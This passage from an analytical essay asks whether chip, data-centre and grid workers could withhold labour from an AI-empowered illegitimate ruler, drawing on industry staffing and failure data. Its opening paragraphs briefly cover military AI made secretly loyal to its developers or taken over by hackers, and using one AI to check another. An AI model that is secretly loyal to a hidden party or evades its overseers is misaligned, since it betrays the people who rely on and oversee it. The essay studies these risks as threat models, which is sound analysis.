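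The ruler would also depend on whoever controls the software. Forethought warns that the developers of military AI could make it secretly loyal to someone else, or that a group with superior hacking skills could take it over. Wiblin mentions that an adversary might switch the machines off. These dangers are greatest for the ruler's bodyguard, where one disloyal machine could be enough to kill the ruler. Davidson suggests using one independently developed AI to check another. This would protect a ruler from a single disloyal supplier, but it would involve a second group of developers. A cautious ruler might keep human bodyguards for years after machines could do the job, and those few people would have more power than most generals.

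All of this assumes that the machines obey the ruler. Davidson thinks AI systems could be made to refuse to take part in a coup, perhaps more reliably than human soldiers do. If governments had built their military AI that way, a ruler would need people able and willing to retrain or replace it before using it against workers.

### Attendance and careful work

The main reply to the argument from force is that a guard can make people turn up but has much more trouble making them work well. This matters a great deal when poor work looks fine at first and causes a fault months later, but hardly at all for loading lorries or digging trenches, where anyone can see how much has been done.

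Working badly can also be easier to sustain than a strike. In the earlier power grid example, a complete strike brings the regime down in 20 days. If guards force every worker back but the crews repair only eight of each day's ten new faults, the backlog reaches the fatal 200 faults after 100 days. The crews could not have lasted that long without pay, but people who turn up still receive wages and food. If substitutes need six months of training, forcing the crews back delays the regime's fall by 80 days but does not prevent it.

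The regime could prevent this by identifying the workers responsible, but poor work is hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose 5 per cent of an honest technician's repairs fail, and 10 per cent of a reluctant one's. After 20 repairs, the honest technician would have one failure on average and the reluctant one two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. After 200 repairs, the averages would be 10 and 20. If the regime then punished anyone with more than 16 failures, it would catch about 80 per cent of the reluctant workers and wrongly punish about 2 per cent of the honest ones. But at two repairs per working day, 200 repairs take nearly five months. The regime also needs to know the normal failure rate, which is hard to establish if the whole trade has slowed down together and conditions differ from those before the takeover.

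AI supervision could greatly shorten the time it takes to detect careless work. A camera on a technician's helmet would let an AI compare each movement with earlier recordings of the same job, and it might notice a skipped step immediately. But this would work best in jobs the AI already understands well enough to direct a beginner, and in those jobs the regime could replace a reluctant worker. Compulsion matters most when the worker knows something that neither the AI nor anyone else available knows, which is also when careless work is hardest to detect. Some results are easy to check even without that knowledge, such as whether a repaired line carries current, but that test would not reveal that the repair will fail next winter.

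Force therefore seems likely to weaken a veto based on scarce labour much more than one based on scarce knowledge. The most useful evidence on how much it weakens the second kind would compare free and forced technicians doing the same job with the same equipment, counting both the repairs completed on the day and the faults that appeared over the following year. The closest available evidence comes from past regimes that conscripted or imprisoned technicians. The number of guards they needed per worker also matters, because a regime that needs one guard for every engineer has mostly replaced its need for willing engineers with a need for willing guards.

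Two demonstrations would be strong evidence that machines can replace the people who apply force. One is a robot that can detain a struggling adult in an ordinary building without seriously injuring them. The other is a large fleet of armed machines that runs for many months with almost no human maintenance. If the fleet came first, a ruler could guard places and threaten people without depending on soldiers or technicians, but would still need people to make arrests.

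## How much human work chip-making still needs

Armed robots, surveillance systems and the AI that directs them run on chips. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, chip-makers had no veto because chips already in data centres kept working longer than a strike could last. Better evidence comes from the companies that make chips, and from Chinese plants that have had to operate without some of the engineers who used to service their machines.

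### From silicon to a finished chip

A chip starts as very pure silicon, which suppliers melt, grow into a crystal and slice into wafers about the size of a dinner plate. Other firms supply gases, chemicals, light-sensitive coatings and polishing materials. Furnaces and automated lines do most of this work, while people check the results and correct small errors before they spoil a batch. TSMC lists five main suppliers for each group of materials and sends its own experts to suppliers' factories to train managers and frontline staff in process control.

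Machines in a chip plant build circuits in layers. They coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts, clean and measure the result, and repeat the cycle many times. In a modern plant, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software chooses the route. Zafar's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports a 2021 talk in which a TSMC executive said that each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines and that AI handled all production and machine adjustment in the company's newest process at the time. People still design the sequence of steps, work out why chips are failing, and open up machines that break.

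The last stage is packaging, in which machines cut the wafer into chips, connect them and seal them. An AI processor also needs stacks of memory chips beside it, often from another company. TSMC is still extending its automatic transport from wafer plants to packaging, and had to develop a new carrier for it. Old buildings make automatic transport harder. A manager at the packaging company Amkor says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* that the ceiling height, the lifts and the openings between floors all have to suit the robots. People move the material in buildings that don't meet these requirements.

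### Four groups of workers

The table gives a rough division of labour in a modern plant.

| Group | What they do | What machines have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Carry wafers, load machines, watch the line | Nearly everything in new plants, less in old ones |
| Process engineers | Set the recipe for each step and trace defects | Routine adjustment and much inspection, but not the start-up of new processes |
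| Equipment engineers | Maintain and repair the plant's machines | Some prediction and diagnosis of faults, but little of the handwork |
| Tool-makers' service staff | Install, upgrade and repair the machines their employer sells | Some diagnosis, but little of the handwork |

TSMC, which divides its staff differently, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025: 44,690 professionals, 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, and 9,582 managers. The number of technicians had risen by about 2 per cent in a year, and professionals by about 10 per cent. This is consistent with new machines needing few extra people to tend them but many extra engineers. The figures do not show how many people it takes to keep existing plants running, because the professionals include researchers working on processes that are years from production.

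The pandemic gives a better idea of which workers have to be on site. In March 2020, after an employee tested positive, TSMC introduced its first large-scale remote working policy and asked staff to work split shifts, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Chip production in Taiwan was never really disrupted. AmCham Taiwan's *How Taiwan Semiconductors Won Against COVID-19* (2020) attributes this to automation, remote work and the government's early control of the virus. The executive in Zafar's article said that only equipment engineers had needed to be in the plants, and that others could oversee production from elsewhere in Taiwan or even the United States.

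His account is second-hand, and the people at home were still working. If process engineers refuse to log in, the plant loses their work, as it would if they refused to come in. But a regime could replace them with suitable remote workers or an AI, whereas it would need equipment engineers on site.

Those engineers have to be willing as well as skilled. Chiang Shan-yi, a former joint chief operating officer of TSMC, told an interviewer that when a machine broke down at two in the morning, the company called an equipment engineer, who did not complain. According to the Taipei Times (2022), he thought this culture was one of the main reasons for TSMC's success. A ruler could force an engineer to come in, but could not count on the engineer to work with the same care.

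It is hard to say how long it would take to train replacements. TSMC gives newcomers six to eight weeks of training, including on equipment, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC holds equipment engineer workshop to strengthen industry academia collaboration*. That may be enough for routine maintenance under supervision. But the average employee has worked there for almost nine years, and TSMC recruits each equipment engineer to master one kind of machine, such as those for etching or lithography, so the etching team could not immediately take over if the lithography team went on strike.

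The tool-makers' service staff are even more specialised. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees for the thousands of machines it has installed worldwide, or roughly one to five people per machine. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, first-line engineers work at the machine while a second-line engineer studies its data remotely and plans the repair. The local team solves about 95 per cent of problems and refers the rest to colleagues elsewhere in the region.

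The remaining 5 per cent could slowly shut down a plant that lost contact with those colleagues. Suppose each lithography machine has one serious problem a month and stops for good if the local team cannot solve it. Each machine then has a 5 per cent chance of stopping in any month, and half will have stopped after about 13 months. In practice the plant would probably last longer, because the local team would learn and could repair some machines with parts from broken ones.

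### Why machines moved wafers long before they could repair machines

Moving a wafer is nearly the same job every time. The boxes that hold wafers are all the same shape, the stops are fixed, and the vehicles run on rails where nothing gets in their way. Companies could also design new plants around the transport system. Old plants with low ceilings are hard to adapt, which is why the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to use humanoid robots.

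STMicro expects to deploy more than 100 humanoid robots over the next few years. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* describes a video of the first one loading a wafer carrier into a machine, and notes that specialised equipment already does this in modern plants in Taiwan, Korea and the United States. The robots would therefore mostly replace operators, who already had the least leverage. A robot that could find and repair a fault inside a lithography machine would be much stronger evidence that equipment engineers were becoming replaceable.

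Faults vary far more than deliveries do. ASML's most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, made by firing lasers at 60,000 droplets of tin a second. The company's lithography systems produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts, and a fault may involve several of them at once. Whoever makes the repair then has to reach inside without contaminating anything. Joel Warner, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in Texas, told a conference that fitting a rubber sealing ring or driving a screw is still a significant challenge for robots. Lam Research, an American tool-maker, has put a maintenance robot into a customer's plant and says it helps with complex tasks, but Semiconductor Engineering notes that such robots rely on human direction.

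AI will probably take over diagnosis before manual repairs. Second-line engineers read data and plan repairs, which is desk work, and AI is improving quickly at desk work. ASML already uses AI to predict failures, gives its engineers chatbots that search its records, and is developing agents to find the causes of faults. It still describes EUV machines as relying "heavily on human expertise". If the agents become good enough, they could guide less experienced engineers through repairs, as ASML's human experts did by headset in 2020. A regime would then need fewer experts, but just as many people who can carefully do the repairs by hand.

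Starting a new process is also difficult because nobody has a record of how it behaves. Engineers first have to make it stable and then raise the yield, the share of chips that work. TSMC's 2-nanometre process moved from the first phase to the second in 2025. A change that helps at one step may cause defects at another, and engineers find out only after wafers have gone through the plant. AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. A ruler content with existing chips could skip this work.

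TSMC has also written down a surprising amount of its knowledge. Between 2013 and 2025 its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system, and the company is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. These records weaken Lee's thought experiment about a vanished chip workforce, at least where a ruler controls the company's computers and can train AI on their contents. The question remains open because no one can measure how much engineers know but have never registered.

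### Chinese plants without the tool-makers' engineers

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment and related services to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the toolmakers' employees could no longer install new machines or replace faulty parts at YMTC, a memory chip company in Wuhan. YMTC also lost American staff who had helped it catch up with foreign rivals, according to TrendForce. The effect on the plant was much like a strike by its outside specialists, except that a foreign government ordered it and also cut off new machines.

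YMTC seemed to be in serious trouble. SCMP's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC making progress* says that losing sales and service from Lam and another American firm, KLA, threw mass production of YMTC's best chip into doubt. eeNews Europe's *China is not backing down on memory, says Yole* reported that the consultancy Yole thought output was effectively capped at 115,000 to 120,000 wafers a month.

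YMTC had tried to buy as many machines and spare parts as it could just before the rules took effect. It then worked with Chinese firms on replacements for parts that wear out, such as wafer holders, according to SCMP's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties*. By September 2024, Chinese machines were handling major production steps, although the company still relied on key tools from ASML and Lam, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* cites an expected capacity of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and a plan for 150,000. YMTC had also begun mass production of a more advanced chip. The capacity figures are forecasts and plans, not counts of finished wafers, but the expansion suggests that the company's machines were not steadily failing.

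SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, did worse. Its revenue grew by 1.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, below its forecast of 6 to 8 per cent. SMM's *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025) reports that the co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said fewer chips had met the required standard because of a problem during annual maintenance and the poor performance of some new machines. Bloomberg Law's *China's Top Chipmaker SMIC Warns Production Issues Hit Sales* (2025) reports that the company expected sales to fall by 4 to 6 per cent in the second quarter, while projections had been for a rise of about 8 per cent. That would leave sales roughly an eighth below expectations.

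The trade press linked this to the servicing ban. Electronics Weekly's *SMIC Q2 revenues to take 6% hit* (2025) repeated the explanation that SMIC's own engineers had done maintenance usually done by suppliers' engineers. Zhao called the incident isolated and did not blame missing foreigners. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* reports that suppliers had rushed deliveries and skipped the usual tests, which could also explain the trouble with new machines. Even if the ban caused all the trouble, it did not stop SMIC from shipping 15 per cent more wafers that quarter than in the previous one. The damage was to quality and price, and Zhao expected it to last four or five months.

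ASML's machines were under looser restrictions. In August 2024, van Gerven reported in *ASML faces more restrictions in China* that the Dutch government planned to let some licences for maintenance and spare parts expire. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* that ASML could still do basic maintenance in China but not significant upgrades. It also reported that independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, were doing the upgrades with second-hand parts. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would tighten the limits on servicing machines already in China.

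The Chinese cases suggest that trained local engineers can replace most of the tool-makers' staff, with some loss of quality. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if the local engineers went on strike, because those engineers stayed at work throughout. They also don't cover EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China and which a regime would want for making the most advanced AI chips.

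### Workers beyond the ruler's reach

The people with the rarest skills are spread across several countries. TSMC's four largest sites, all in Taiwan, can process more than 13 million wafers a year, about three quarters of the capacity TSMC reports for all its plants. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines there, and 70 per cent of its research staff work in the country, according to its *2025 Tax Report*. It buys about 80 per cent of its materials and components from other companies, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and its *2025 Annual Report* gives the number of suppliers as 5,100. Among the other major tool-makers, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and Lam and KLA are American.

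No ruler could coerce all these people, and what a ruler could do would depend on the country. In the United States, a regime could pressure the staff of TSMC's Arizona plant, which has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the ASML engineers who work nearby. It could not force ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven to send them parts. ASML keeps spares close to its customers and meets more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours, so a cutoff might not affect a plant at once, but the spares would not be replaced as they were used.

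A regime in Taiwan would have the biggest chip plants and most of their engineers within its borders. But Evertiq's *ASML* reports that ASML has told the Dutch government it can disable its EUV machines remotely, and that the "small army of technicians" the machines need would probably leave if China invaded. Most other countries have no advanced chip plant to seize, so their rulers would depend on foreigners continuing to sell them chips.

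Refusing to work also costs engineers much less income if they are based abroad. A striking engineer at home soon runs out of money, but an ASML engineer who stops serving one country can keep earning a salary by serving others. That engineer can hold out almost indefinitely, provided that the employer and its government agree to the refusal.

Foreign companies may not be free to decide whom they service. Van Gerven reported that Washington had threatened to act unilaterally to stop servicing in China if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop it themselves. The MATCH Act, still a proposal in early December 2026, would give such allies 150 days to match American limits before the United States applied its own controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according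 to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). If an illegitimate ruler controlled the United States, the same kind of pressure might force foreign companies to keep servicing American plants.

A ruler who lost ASML's help could also look for its former employees, as Chinese plants apparently have. ASML announced plans to cut about 1,700 jobs when it reported its 2025 results, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. Many of those workers may never have repaired a machine, though.

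Replacing the tool-makers altogether takes much longer. A Chinese company announced a lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, and SMIC has been testing another. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* still puts China at least a decade behind ASML. AI that could do most of the research might shorten that gap considerably.

### How long a stock of chips would last

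A strike by equipment engineers could stop a chip plant within weeks. If each machine needs a repair about once a month, half of them would have stopped after three weeks without repairs. Production would probably end sooner, because every wafer has to pass through some types of machine that the plant has only a few of. But the ruler could still use the chips the plant had already made.

How long those chips last depends on how many the regime has to spare, how fast they fail and how its needs change. Suppose it starts with *K* times the computing power it needs, loses a fraction *f* of its chips each year, and its needs grow by a fraction *g* each year. It runs short after *t* years, where

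t = ln K ÷ ln[(1 + g) ÷ (1 − f)]

The table uses the same failure rate as the earlier example, 10% a year, though real rates depend partly on how well people run the data centres.

| Yearly change in the computing power needed | Regime starts with twice what it needs | Regime starts with ten times what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20 per cent | Does not run short | Does not run short |
| No change | 6.6 years | 22 years |
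| Rises by 50 per cent | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Doubles | 10 months | 2.9 years |

If a fifth of the chips failed each year instead of a tenth, the 6.6 years would shrink to 3.1. But better software lets the same chips do more, which is why the first row has no end date. A ruler could also seize chips that now serve businesses and the public. For a regime whose main task is to watch and control a population, a reserve of several years seems a cautious estimate, and decades are possible.

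Chip workers therefore could not stop a seizure of power, which is over in days or months. Workers inside the country could not bring down the regime afterwards either, unless it was in an arms race or had started with too few chips, because they would run out of money long before the regime ran out of computing power. Foreign tool-makers have more leverage. If they can refuse to supply the regime indefinitely and would take ten years to replace, they pass the test for a veto against a regime whose chips last 6.6 years. The veto would be weak, because the regime could use those years to develop cruder machines or find a foreign supplier willing to sell to it, and chips well behind the best might be enough to keep it in power.

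Chip workers could do more by slowing the regime's growth, because that would give other groups more time. A ruler who wants a million robots to replace soldiers and repair crews needs processors for the robots and computing power to train and direct them. If the supply of new chips stops, the ruler has to divide the existing stock between these uses, and may have to keep some of the soldiers and repair crews for years longer. The delay would be shorter if the robots could run on older chips, which many more plants can make.

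## Who keeps data centres and the power grid running

A regime could rely for years on the chips it already has, but only if people keep them powered, cooled and in repair. A large data centre needs a few hundred people for this. The electricity grid that supplies it needs far more. Losing some of these grid workers would affect the regime within hours, while losing others would affect it only after years.

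### Who works in a data centre

Server technicians replace failed parts and cables. Electricians maintain the transformers, switches and backup batteries that power the machines, and cooling engineers maintain the chillers, pumps and pipes that remove the heat. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) also lists guards, and logistics staff who order and receive parts.

Published headcounts vary widely, partly because companies count different people and tend to promise jobs. Pitcock, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, says an AI site typically has a staff of more than 1,000. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs for a typical data centre. In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is one of several companies involved, Quartz (2026) reports that the main developer has committed to 57 permanent jobs and another plans to hire over 100 people.

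Staff per megawatt is easier to compare. The industry told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit body, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. According to VACo, which represents the state's counties, about 340 such buildings together need 5 gigawatts, or about 15 megawatts each. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* gives figures for Google's Kansas City campus and the power of the Abilene site, and Airswift's *8 data center projects in the U.S. creating job opportunities* covers Meta's Louisiana site.

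| Site | Power (megawatts) | Permanent staff | Staff per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical building in Virginia | 15 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Google, Kansas City | 500 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Meta, Louisiana | 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| Abilene, at the contractual minimum | 1,000 | 57 | 0.06 |
| Abilene, at Oracle's typical figure | 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1 |

The large new sites need fewer people per gigawatt, probably because a rack of AI processors draws much more electricity than a rack of ordinary servers. A regime with ten gigawatts of data centres would need about 2,500 people at Meta's ratio and 10,000 at Oracle's. Staff work in shifts, so a site with 200 employees has perhaps 40 or 50 there at a time.

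Replacing data-centre staff would take some effort even in peacetime. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, 51 per cent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, according to Quartz.

Building a site takes many more people than running it. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, estimates that each megawatt of capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labour to build the data centre and six to build the power plant. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site with its own generation takes about 11,000 person-years to build. A ruler could avoid most of this dependence on skilled labour by not adding capacity.

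### How fast capacity would fall without repairs

Most AI hardware failures do not need a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 processors in which restarting the software cleared 73 per cent of failures. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the most common fault at IBM was a slow connection inside the server, which a reset fixed at least 95 per cent of the time.

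Other faults need people to repair or replace hardware. About 2 per cent of IBM's servers crashed each month over two years, and 5 per cent in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the processors, which usually had to go back to the vendor. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules, so they got those servers running again much sooner.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers newer hardware, reports 17 failures in 55 days among 63 servers with 504 processors. In the study *Leto* cites, a restart did not fix 27 per cent of such failures. If the same share of Lablup's failures permanently disabled a server, 38 per cent of the servers would be out of action after a year without repairs.

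The table extends these rates into the future and compares them with the 10 per cent a year assumed in the earlier examples. The last two columns show how long the regime could last if its need for computing power stayed the same.

| Failure rate | Servers left after a year | Regime starts with twice what it needs | Regime starts with ten times what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year (earlier assumption) | 90 per cent | 6.6 years | 22 years |
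| IBM's average | 78 per cent | 2.9 years | 9.5 years |
| Lablup's rate, 27 per cent needing repair | 62 per cent | 1.4 years | 4.8 years |
| IBM's worst rate, sustained | 54 per cent | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

The earlier assumption was therefore too favourable to the regime. The new figures may underestimate how long servers would last, though, because they are calculated as if every server were equally likely to fail. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators had to exclude a server from jobs. Once the worst machines are gone, the rest may last longer. But ageing and newer designs could make failures more frequent. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 processors had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the previous generation.

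At any of these failure rates, server technicians could not stop the regime by refusing to work. Even if they could hold out for 60 days, the regime would still have 90 to 96 per cent of its servers at the end. IBM keeps about a tenth of its servers as spares, which would cover two to five months of failures.

In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube filled with nitrogen and ran them on the seabed off Orkney for two years without repairs. They failed at an eighth of the rate of servers on land, and the operators took the broken ones offline. The team thought the main reasons for the low failure rate were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into things. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) puts the losses below 1 per cent but warns that unrepaired failures could add up over longer periods.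 The test also used ordinary servers, not AI processors. Still, people do cause some of the faults they repair. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found about twice as many human errors as hardware errors in Facebook's data-centre networks.

Cables fail in large numbers because there are so many of them. Google engineer Ryohei Urata said that a typical cluster of the company's TPUv4 processors has about a million optical links and that about 40 fail each day, according to Converge Digest. If nobody replaced them, about 1.5 per cent would have failed after a year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a lower rate at the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month.

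Even a few broken links can stop a training run, because thousands of processors have to work in step. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that in Meta's research clusters, a job on 1,024 processors failed every 7.9 hours on average, compared with every 47.7 days for a job on eight. Software now handles much of this problem. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Resiliency at Scale* how Google's clusters automatically route traffic around faults. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that a system OpenAI has used for its latest models had many network failures during training, but very few stopped a job or slowed it much. A regime that only runs finished models is even less vulnerable, because each copy needs far fewer processors and losing one copy does not affect the others.

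After software has isolated a broken server, a person still has to fix it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of new and unreliable processors where better automation raised availability from 86.3 to 98.3 per cent. The main remaining delay in repairs was the schedule of the outside firm that did them. Data centres, like chip plants, depend partly on specialists who work for other companies.

Power and cooling faults are more serious than server faults because a single one can shut down a whole hall. Operators install spare units to prevent this, but spares only help for long if someone repairs the first failed unit before the second fails. For example, a hall might have five cooling units and need four. If each unit fails once every two years on average and nobody repairs them, the first failure comes after about five months and the second about six months later, so the hall overheats after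 about 11 months. Real systems would probably fail sooner because they also need filters changed and water treated. Electricians and cooling engineers therefore have more leverage than server technicians, but still not enough to win a strike that lasts only 60 days.

Plans for data centres in orbit, which people could not easily visit, give another estimate of the maintenance work. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that each megawatt would need about 70 unplanned or wear-related replacements and 323 to 349 planned upgrades a year. Robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on this work per megawatt, about a third of one person's working year. That is close to the staffing per megawatt at Google's and Meta's large sites, but the comparison is loose because those sites also employ guards and the orbital hardware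 does not exist yet. A regime could postpone most of the upgrades. Turyshev's design assumes equipment made for robots to replace, but he still thinks resident human crews might be worthwhile at several hundred megawatts or more.

### Meta's robot trials

Meta is testing whether robots can work on equipment made for people. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine, which interviewed current and former Meta workers.

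| Machine | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots with two arms each, from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | On trial in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 |
| Gen3 arm from Kinova | Switching servers off and on | On trial |
| Machines from ABB | Taking components out and pushing them back in | On trial in New Albany, Ohio |
| Small finger-like device | Pressing the power button on small computers | In use |
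| Tugger robots | Moving heavy server racks | In use at several sites |
| Inventory robots | Tracking equipment and inspecting failures | In use at several sites |

The cabling robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Staff have to move some machines between buildings by hand, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that many workers complain about the robots' long charging times. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of hardware a regime would most want to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

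One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually take over up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles. If that is right, a team of 50 cable technicians could shrink to as few as ten. But the robot still needs supervision, and the estimate does not cover everyone on the site. Microsoft has already shown two robot arms completing part of the job, with one arm moving cables aside while the other plugs in a transceiver, the part that connects an optical cable to a switch.

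Some workers are at least as worried about losing the skilled part of their jobs. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) quotes one who said that Meta no longer wants people who can think independently or do complex troubleshooting, but "smart hands" who are "just capable enough to follow AI instructions" without making mistakes. AI-directed labour of this kind would weaken technicians even if the robots never worked. Morale at Altoona was low, and someone familiar with the staff's group chats said the general feeling was that robots would replace everyone within a few years.

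Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, replied that the country has a major shortage of skilled workers and that "we need more workers, not fewer". The company has started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Both sides may be right, since Meta is expanding so fast that it could need fewer people per server and still hire more in total. It is also training people mostly for different work from what its robots are learning to do, and none of the robot trials involves repairing a chiller or a high-voltage switch.

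### Who works on the grid

Workers in four occupations do most of the operation and repair of the American grid. The employment figures below are rounded from Bureau of Labor Statistics data for the mid-2020s.

| Occupation | Workers | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | 10,000 | A year or more on the job, and a certificate |
| Power plant operators | 35,000 | Several years, and a licence for nuclear reactors |
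| Substation technicians | Over 20,000 | Three to four years |
| Line crews | 120,000 | Three to four years |

Together they make up roughly one in 900 American workers. The figures leave out many mechanics and engineers who work at power plants.

Control-room operators keep supply equal to demand, decide which plants should run and approve any switching before a crew touches a line. Computers already adjust the output of many plants every few seconds. The rest of the job is desk work that is well recorded, so AI could probably do it before any other job on the grid, if the regime trusted it enough. Until then, supervisors and trainers could fill some of the shifts. Operators also work together in a few places. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had a few dozen live on site to avoid COVID-19. A regime could guard a group that size, or treat it well, quite easily.

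Staffing at power plants depends on the energy source. A nuclear plant employs several hundred people and a large gas plant a few dozen, while most wind and solar farms run with nobody on site between visits from travelling technicians.

Substation technicians test and repair the transformers, circuit breakers and protective relays that connect parts of the grid. This equipment may be anywhere from new to 50 years old, and undocumented repairs probably make the technicians harder to replace with guided beginners than one would expect from their number alone.

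Line crews put up poles, replace wires and repair storm damage, often at height and in bad weather. Utilities regularly lend each other crews. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from other parts of the country. A ruler could use borrowed crews to break a local strike, but not a national one.

Finding new workers would be slow. *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that the American power industry and its suppliers will need about 500,000 extra people by 2030, often in jobs that take three to four years to learn. Only 45,000 people started energy apprenticeships in 2024, and closing the gap would take 65,000 a year. *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had earlier reported an estimate of 760,000 from the bank's asset-management arm, including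 207,000 specialists in transmission and distribution. The difference between the two estimates shows that they are rough.

Much of this demand comes from building new plants and lines, so a regime would not need another 500,000 people to keep the present grid going. The shortage matters more because it would make existing workers hard to replace. If all 120,000 line workers refused to work, a regime would need every new energy apprentice for more than two and a half years to replace them, and would then need three to four years to train them. Instructors would also be scarce. CSIS reports that experienced electricians can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as instructors.

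### Robots on power lines

Shortages also encourage utilities to buy robots, and China has gone furthest. Burleigh reports that a robot repaired power lines in the Wuhan area in 2022 and that humanoids have taken over some inspections at a power facility in Guangzhou. In 2026, China announced a $1 billion plan for the State Grid Corporation to buy about 8,500 inspection and maintenance robots, at an average of nearly $120,000 each. State Grid supplies more than a billion people, so the plan would provide about one robot for every 130,000 of them.

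Inspecting power lines is easier to automate than repairing them. A drone can photograph a tower in minutes, and software can spot a cracked insulator or a tree growing too close to the wires. This saves much walking, climbing and helicopter time, but someone still has to fix the problems.

Crews can do some repairs on live lines, without cutting off the power, using insulated tools and platforms. Robots suit parts of this work because it is dangerous for people and involves a few standard steps, such as stripping a wire and fixing a clamp to it. The usual machine is an arm on a lifting truck. People drive it to the site, put it in position, choose the task and step in when something doesn't fit. Robots are much further from being able to do the work needed after a storm, when a crew may also have to clear a road, cut up a tree and set a new pole in soft ground before it can touch a wire.

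Drones might help a regime even if they never fix anything. If half the crews were on strike, good inspection data from drones would let the other half fix the most important faults first, and the grid would last longer.

### From hours to years

A regime could manage much longer without some groups than without others. The table gives rough judgements, assuming the grid is in good condition when the strike starts.

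| Work that stops | When the regime would probably feel it |
|---|---|
| Control rooms | Within hours or days |
| Nuclear and coal plants | Within hours or days |
| Gas plants | Within days or weeks |
| Wind and solar farms | After months |
| Storm repair | After the next severe storm |
| Routine maintenance | After one or more years |

A power grid can fail quickly when its operators don't know what is happening. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at a utility in Ohio. The operators were at their desks but did not realise they were losing lines, and within about two hours the failures had spread and cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If the control room were empty, failures could go unnoticed in the same way. But the grid might also run for several days without trouble, which would give the regime time to find substitutes.

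Overgrown trees helped cause the same blackout by touching heavily loaded lines. Because trees grow slowly, a utility that stops trimming them may not notice a problem until a hot afternoon several years later. Workers who stopped routine maintenance would run out of money long before then.

Nuclear plants, which supply almost a fifth of American electricity, depend on their staff more immediately. American rules require a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, and a reactor without them has to shut down. A regime could waive the rule, as the government waived some training rules for air traffic controllers, but a mistake would be far more dangerous.

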